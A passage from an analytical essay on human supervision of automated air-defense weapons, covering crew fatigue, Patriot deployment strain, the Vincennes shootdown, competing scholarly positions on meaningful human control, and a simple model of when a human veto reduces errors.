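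In 2021, GAO found that ships were applying the fatigue policy inconsistently and that the new schedules had not given sailors the sleep they needed (Military Times, 2021). Two years later, the Navy reported that surface sailors averaged 5.25 hours of sleep a day. Its standard calls for at least 7.5 hours available for sleep, but the two figures are not exactly comparable because people rarely sleep for all the time available. The Navy also told Congress that most deployed ships had met its fatigue goals, but it could not produce documents to confirm this, according to Naval Technology's *US Navy must continue to address sailor fatigue, GAO says*.

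A better schedule can't add to the crew's total hours. A sailor who works four hours on and eight off stands watch for eight hours a day. With 7.5 hours for sleep, that leaves 8.5 hours for maintenance, drills, meals and everything else. If a shortage of people cuts the number of watch groups from three to two, each sailor stands watch for 12 hours a day and only 4.5 hours are left, so sleep is likely to suffer. GAO lists crew shortages among the remaining obstacles, along with bad mattresses and limited data on fatigue.

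*The Sleep Regularity Index*, a paper on watch schedules, notes that having more groups of watchkeepers gives each sailor more time for sleep in principle, but that the time of day affects how well they can use it. Eight free hours in the middle of the day are less useful for sleep than eight at night.

None of this measures how well a tired crew identifies aircraft. *Sleep in the United States Military*, another review, calls studies of military shift schedules sparse, partly because researchers can't interrupt a mission to collect data. In the *Gettysburg* case, investigators found that crews in the ship's strike group often worked on limited sleep between long shifts, but that finding covers the group as a whole, not specifically the sailors on watch during the shooting.

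### Repeated deployments

Patriot crews also face strain over years, because their units deploy so often. Major General Sean Gainey (2023) told Congress in written testimony that the Pentagon's goal was three days at home for every day deployed. The Patriot force had missed that goal for several years, and the Army had extended a significant number of deployments at least once. Defense News (2023) reported that every Patriot unit was by then below the Pentagon's red line of two years at home for each year away. One Texas battalion that left in October 2023 expected to return by March, but the Army kept it deployed until June, according to Army Times (2024).

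In July 2025, the Army's vice chief of staff still called Patriot units the Army's most stressed element and announced up to four new battalions (Lacdan, 2025, *Army to bolster Patriot fleet with additional battalions*). A year later, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026) listed three planned battalions, one in each fiscal year from 2029 to 2031.

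The Army has 15 battalions, and Major Peter Mitchell, an air defense officer writing for the Modern War Institute, says it needs one of them for testing and modernization. With the other 14, it can keep 3.5 battalions deployed at a time and still meet the three-to-one goal, or about 4.7 at the red line. Three more battalions would raise those figures to 4.25 and about 5.7, a gain of about one deployed battalion at most. Mitchell writes that the old cycle of deploying, resetting and training has shrunk to deploying alone. If he is right, the practice plan in the previous section would be hard to carry out, because these units no longer have the time it requires.

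The war with Iran has made the watch less quiet. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* reports that the command in charge of Army air defense in the Middle East shot down more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months. The command's senior warrant officer said soldiers accept that they are the enemy's first target and go into a "high-vigilance, high-focus mode". That is only his impression, and Mackworth's experiment gives some reason to doubt it, since telling people to be on high alert did not improve their watching. But these crews get regular practice against real attacks.

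They may become exhausted as a result. Stewart (2026), in *US troops, families adjust to new normal of Iran war*, describes exchanges of fire every few days and quotes a remark that staying constantly at "Level 10" alert is very stressful. He was writing about US forces in the region generally. Attacks every few days may also be hard on a crew because they are too frequent for anyone to relax but leave long, quiet watches in between.

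### Leaving before they are proficient

Hawley writes that Patriot operators do not stay in hands-on console jobs long enough to become truly proficient, and he blames routine Army personnel practices. He adds that training before 2003 concentrated on certifying crews to join the unit's rotation and did too little to develop their skill after that.

Small changes in time at the console can have large effects. If operators stay for T months after qualifying and need P months to become proficient, the share who are proficient at any time is

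(T − P)/T,

provided that new operators arrive at a steady rate. Suppose proficiency takes 18 months (an invented figure). If operators stay for 36 months, half of them are proficient. If they stay for 24 months, a quarter are, and if they leave four months earlier still, only a tenth are. At those three rates, the chance that a randomly chosen crew of three includes at least one proficient operator is 88%, 58% and 27%. A commander can improve on chance by putting one experienced person in each crew, but only while there are enough to go around.

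Deployment strain can shorten soldiers' time in the job. Sherman (2021), in *Senior DOD official*, reported that Pentagon leaders were concerned that the pace and unpredictability of deployments were driving soldiers out of Patriot units. Adding battalions spreads the remaining experience more thinly because, as Mitchell points out, each new battalion takes its experienced people from existing units and the air defense school. If the Army goes from 15 battalions to 18 with the same number of proficient operators, their share of all operators falls by a sixth, for example from 50% to 42%, until newcomers become proficient.

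Counts of filled positions can hide shortages. Task & Purpose reported 7,800 soldiers for 7,479 air defense positions, but the 7,800 included trainees and soldiers between assignments. GAO recommended removing Navy rules that let junior sailors count as filling senior sailors' positions.

### A boring job with heavy responsibility

Bainbridge also explains why people might not want to stay in the job. She calls monitoring without the skill to take over one of the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. Skilled operators know they can cope if something goes wrong. Skill also gives workers status, at work and outside it. When automation takes the skill out of a job, she writes, workers may insist on high pay as the last sign of a status the job no longer justifies.

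Bainbridge describes a plant whose operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. She doesn't say why. They may have been bored, distrusted the controller or wanted to keep their skills. Hart's participants used the controls far more than their mission required, which suggests that boredom alone can be enough. Forbidding such behavior doesn't remove its cause, and a missile crew that experimented with its system's modes during a quiet night could kill someone.

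Bainbridge also cites a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues (1979), in which control system operators reported less stress and better health where information about the process was coherent and the process was easy to control. They reported more stress and poorer health where the process was fast, and a stronger sense of achievement where their activities were varied. These are correlations, and healthier people may have held the better jobs. But a Patriot crew's work seems unfavorable in several of these respects, since an attack is fast, the tasks left to the crew are disconnected, and the crew has few ways to influence an engagement.

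An article in Small Wars Journal recommends recruitment and retention incentives for air defenders. Money may persuade soldiers to stay, but it does not make them better at the job or give them more reason to take pride in it. Longer postings, with a demanding console qualification that other soldiers respected, might improve both their skill and their pride in the work. These postings would be easier to offer if soldiers could also count on more time at home.

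## What the argument implies for how much to automate

Writers who disagree about automated weapons often agree that a person who mostly watches a machine is a weak safeguard. Some want to rely on that person less and test the weapon more, some want to train crews better, and some want to prohibit weapons that depend on such a person. Others reject the idea that people are the weak part. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after the cruiser's crew misread correct data in the ship's computer, which makes the case a useful test of these positions.

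### A correct display and a wrong report

On July 3, 1988, the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civil and military aircraft. The airliner climbed steadily inside a civil air corridor and sent a civil transponder code. About seven minutes after detecting it, the ship fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the plane.

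Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight*, compared the ship's recordings with the crew's memories. The recordings showed the aircraft climbing throughout. 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Three others supported him, though perhaps not independently. The captain's main air defense adviser passed the report on without checking his own console. He later said that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

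Medical experts who advised the inquiry suggested that the petty officer was so sure an F-14 fighter was attacking that his mind rejected data that did not fit. Bode and Watts point to a more mechanical cause. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who looked up the old number could have seen an aircraft descending.

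The equipment also helped create the belief that the airliner was an F-14. An IFF console briefly picked up a military code that Iranian F-14s used, possibly from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. An operator had to move the area the console was querying by hand to follow the airliner. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time.

A more automatic ship probably would not have held fire. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his review of the inquiry that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and left that to human judgment. Local US directives required ships to treat every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". A computer that fired according to that rule would have shot at the airliner too, unless its programmers had given enough weight to the climb, the corridor and the civil code.

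Crowe also doubted that the altitude error was decisive. But General George Crist, who headed US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. If Crowe was right, a crew that read its consoles perfectly might still have fired.

A second crew did better with the same radar data. As Bode and Watts recount, the frigate USS *Sides* received the data through a link, and its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft. The *Sides* did not have Aegis. It was also about 18 miles away and not fighting the gunboats, so its crew probably had an easier job. The *Vincennes* crew introduced an error that the machine had not made, but the decision on the *Sides* shows that relying on human judgment did not make that error inevitable.

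### Testing the weapon instead of trusting the supervisor

Mary Cummings, whose student ran the four-hour drone experiment at MIT, was a Navy fighter pilot before she became a professor. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that people who must make life-and-death decisions in seconds, with too much information, do not have meaningful control. She thinks people have the most control when they decide beforehand which targets to attack and under what conditions. She proposes "meaningful human certification" at two levels. A person would certify that the target is legitimate, and tests would have to show that the weapon identifies and attacks it better than people would in similar circumstances.

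Her main evidence is two mistakes. In 1994 US fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One controller had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but the controller speaking to the fighters did not know this. One investigation counted 130 human errors. In 1999 planners supplied the wrong coordinates for a US bomb, which hit the target it was given, the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and killed three journalists.

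Cummings therefore treats fixed and moving targets differently. She thinks a Tomahawk cruise missile already does better than a pilot against a well-mapped building. She would keep people in charge for moving or unexpected targets, because computer vision was too unreliable when she wrote. A program that recognized a school bus on the road could fail when the bus was lying on its side. But if a machine ever proves better than people with such targets, she thinks armed forces will be obliged to use it. Her proposal is about offensive weapons, and she accepts that defensive systems such as Patriot need authority to launch by themselves, because people cannot always respond in time.

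Certification works only if the tests resemble the war, and Cummings concedes that engineers do not yet know how to test learning systems for rare errors. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one target in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 trials without an error, and they would still learn little about any enemy tactic the trials left out. Someone must also act on the results, which the Army did not fully do with Patriot before 2003.

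The *Vincennes* case adds another difficulty, because Aegis would have passed a test of its altitude measurements. A useful certificate would have to cover the machine and its crew together, under stress. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident*, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) complained that operational tests of Aegis lacked the kind of stress training that could prepare operators for such a fight.

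### Prudent use

Hawley would keep the automation but adjust it to the threat. Systems would operate near-autonomously against a mass missile attack and under closer human control when friendly aircraft are nearby. He describes current systems as stuck on a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable full automation, because they still need people at critical moments but make it hard for them to help.

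Hawley sets three conditions for the prudent use of automated weapons. Crews must accept that the system is fallible, and they must be expert enough to know when to doubt it. The third condition concerns how armed forces buy such systems. The Pentagon usually fixes detailed requirements at the start, then proceeds step by step through development, testing and fielding. Hawley considers this an obstacle, and he writes elsewhere that users often have to work out for themselves what a system can do. His models are aircraft carrier flight decks, nuclear submarines and air traffic control centers, where people stay wary even when nothing has gone wrong for a long time.

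The 2003 shootings are the best support for Hawley's case, because the Army had taught those crews to trust the system and could have taught them otherwise. But his own account also contains the main reason to doubt his remedy. By 2017 Patriot units still did not meet the standard of the organizations he admires, several of which had needed separate cultures that brought them into conflict with their parent services. He also regards mistakes like those of 2003 as "normal accidents", Charles Perrow's term for failures that a system's characteristics make inevitable. On that view, better crews would make such accidents rarer but would not eliminate them.

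Fogarty judged the training and readiness of the *Vincennes* satisfactory, and the adviser who passed on the false report had served aboard for five years. But the captain had moved him to a different position for operations in the Gulf, and a less experienced officer had taken over as air warfare coordinator. Crist thought this had removed a check on the reports. Even a crew with enough expertise may therefore have it in the wrong positions.

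### Prohibiting control in name only

Bode and Watts agree with Cummings that a supervisor without time to think controls very little, but they want the law to protect the human role. Several of the short-range systems they cataloged, including Russia's Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. Bode and Watts argue that blaming "human error" after an accident draws attention away from the design. They think stricter training is necessary but cannot solve the problem.

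They support the approach of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which has led civil society groups in promoting meaningful human control at United Nations talks. A treaty based on this approach would require states to keep such control and could ban autonomous weapons that do not allow it.

Cummings objects that "meaningful human control" has no agreed meaning. It could cover someone who launches a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or someone who watches it until impact and may abort. Bode and Watts partly answer this by setting conditions for such control. Applied strictly, though, these conditions would prevent a ship's last-ditch defensive gun from firing automatically, and the crew might die as a result. They also base their case on well-known disasters, which cannot show how often supervision has prevented one.

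ARI combined parts of both approaches in 2026. It argues that a person who only monitors a weapon is likely to become a rubber stamp, and it asks Congress for both certification and the five-second minimum for human decisions. Before winning a contract, a developer would have to document its tests, its training data and the system's known failures. To show why this matters, ARI cites Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis program. Its developers had trained it on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine until they added images from there.

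The five-second figure has weaker support. ARI says that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding and gain little after seven. But in one of its sources, the experiment by Lu and colleagues, judgments of speed kept improving for much longer than seven seconds. ARI's exceptions for defensive systems also cover many of the weapons whose crews have the least time.

### Variability as an asset

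Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, apply Bainbridge's idea to the discipline that studies people at work. They argue that since the 1950s it has treated people as unreliable machine parts and has used training, procedures, design and automation to make them more uniform. But real work always differs from what designers imagined, and people keep systems running by adapting to the difference, so attempts to remove human variability remove something the system needs.

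One example comes from heart surgery. Anesthesia teams received a new monitoring system that did not suit their work, so before every operation they relabeled channels and rearranged windows until they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call this the "normal" screen. Another example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no extra training. The pilots did not know about software that could push the nose down, and two aircraft crashed.

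Hollnagel and Dekker do not discuss weapons, but in 2003 the Army expected its crews to be much like their "Worker-as-Imagined", who is obedient most of the time and creative when necessary. Their argument also counts against Cummings's hope of comparing machines with people one task at a time. A machine that takes over one task changes the others, so a weapon that beats people in a test may still perform worse as part of a crew.

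However, the petty officer on the *Vincennes* also departed from what designers had imagined, and his variability contributed to the deaths of 290 people. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variability has to stay "within acceptable limits", but give no way to set those limits for a missile crew. They advise asking workers what gets in their way and why they do things as they do. In a missile battery, this could reveal errors that operators quietly correct and that never reach an accident report.

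### When a veto reduces errors

Whether a human veto helps depends mainly on how often the crew stops wrong shots and how often it stops right ones. Let p be the share of the computer's proposed shots that are wrong, s the share of wrong shots that the crew stops, and v the share of right shots that it stops by mistake. Without a veto, the error rate per proposed shot is p. With one, it is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)v.

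The veto reduces the number of errors only if

s/v > (1 − p)/p.

The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 proposed shots, of which 20 are wrong. All the rates are invented. To stop at least as many wrong shots as right ones, the crew must be at least 49 times as likely to stop a wrong shot as a right one.

| Crew | Wrong shots fired | Right shots stopped | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No veto | 20 | 0 | 20 |
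| Stops 80% of wrong shots and 1% of right ones | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Stops 80% of wrong shots and 3% of right ones | 4 | 29 | 33 |
| Stops 20% of wrong shots and 0.1% of right ones | 16 | 1 | 17 |

A crew that catches 80% of wrong shots can still make matters worse if it also interferes with 3% of right ones, while a crew that catches only 20% can help if it hardly ever interferes with right ones. The more accurate the computer is, the less often the crew can stop right shots and still be useful. If only one proposed shot in 1,000 were wrong, a crew that caught 80% of the errors would have to stop fewer than one right shot in 1,250 to prevent more errors than it caused.

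A crew that reduces errors on a quiet day can increase them in a heavy raid. Suppose the computer proposes to fire at every track it labels hostile, with the error rates used earlier for each case, and the crew stops 80% of wrong shots and 1% of right ones. On the quiet day, the computer proposes 99 right shots and about 500 wrong ones, and the crew cuts errors (wrong shots fired plus right shots stopped) from about 500 to about 101. In the raid, the computer proposes 49,500 right shots and 250 wrong ones, and the crew raises errors from 250 to 545. This supports Hawley's view that the automation setting should depend on the threat.

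A count of errors gives a wrong shot and a missed attacker equal weight. In the raid, the crew's veto stops 200 wrong shots and 495 right ones, so it would still be worth having if a wrong shot did more than about two and a half times as much harm as a missed attacker.

The formula leaves out the kind of error made on the *Vincennes*, where the crew started a mistaken engagement that the computer had not proposed. A navy could prevent such errors by letting crews stop shots but not start them. But the crew could then do nothing about an attacker that the computer had labeled a friend.

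### Disagreements about fact and about value

Cummings, Hawley, and Bode and Watts argue mainly from accidents, which show the errors a crew missed but not the ones it caught, so their evidence doesn't establish how often crews stop wrong shots or right ones. Cummings expects people under time pressure to catch few errors and add many of their own. Hawley thinks expert crews could do much better, though he no longer knows how much expertise is enough. Bode and Watts attribute most failures to how people and machines work together, which implies that both rates would change with the design. If Hollnagel and Dekker are right, crews catch many errors that nobody counts. Simulator trials that mixed right and wrong proposals, together with records of corrections on ordinary watches, would narrow these disagreements.

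Better data on error rates would not settle whether to keep a human veto. Suppose tests showed convincingly that a weapon killed the wrong people half as often without a veto as with one. Cummings would consider it wrong to keep the veto. Bode and Watts would not find the lower error rate sufficient, because they treat human deliberation over the use of force as an obligation in its own right. They would presumably ask for a weapon slow enough, or limited enough, for a person to question its choices, even if that made the defense less effective.

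The positions also differ over who should answer for a mistake. Cummings wants to end US weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents, which would give them a reason to find faults before a sale. Bode and Watts worry that operators may be blamed for failing at a job nobody could do well. A commander who keeps a person at the console mainly so that someone is responsible has not made the weapon safer, and by Bode and Watts's standard has not kept it under human control either.
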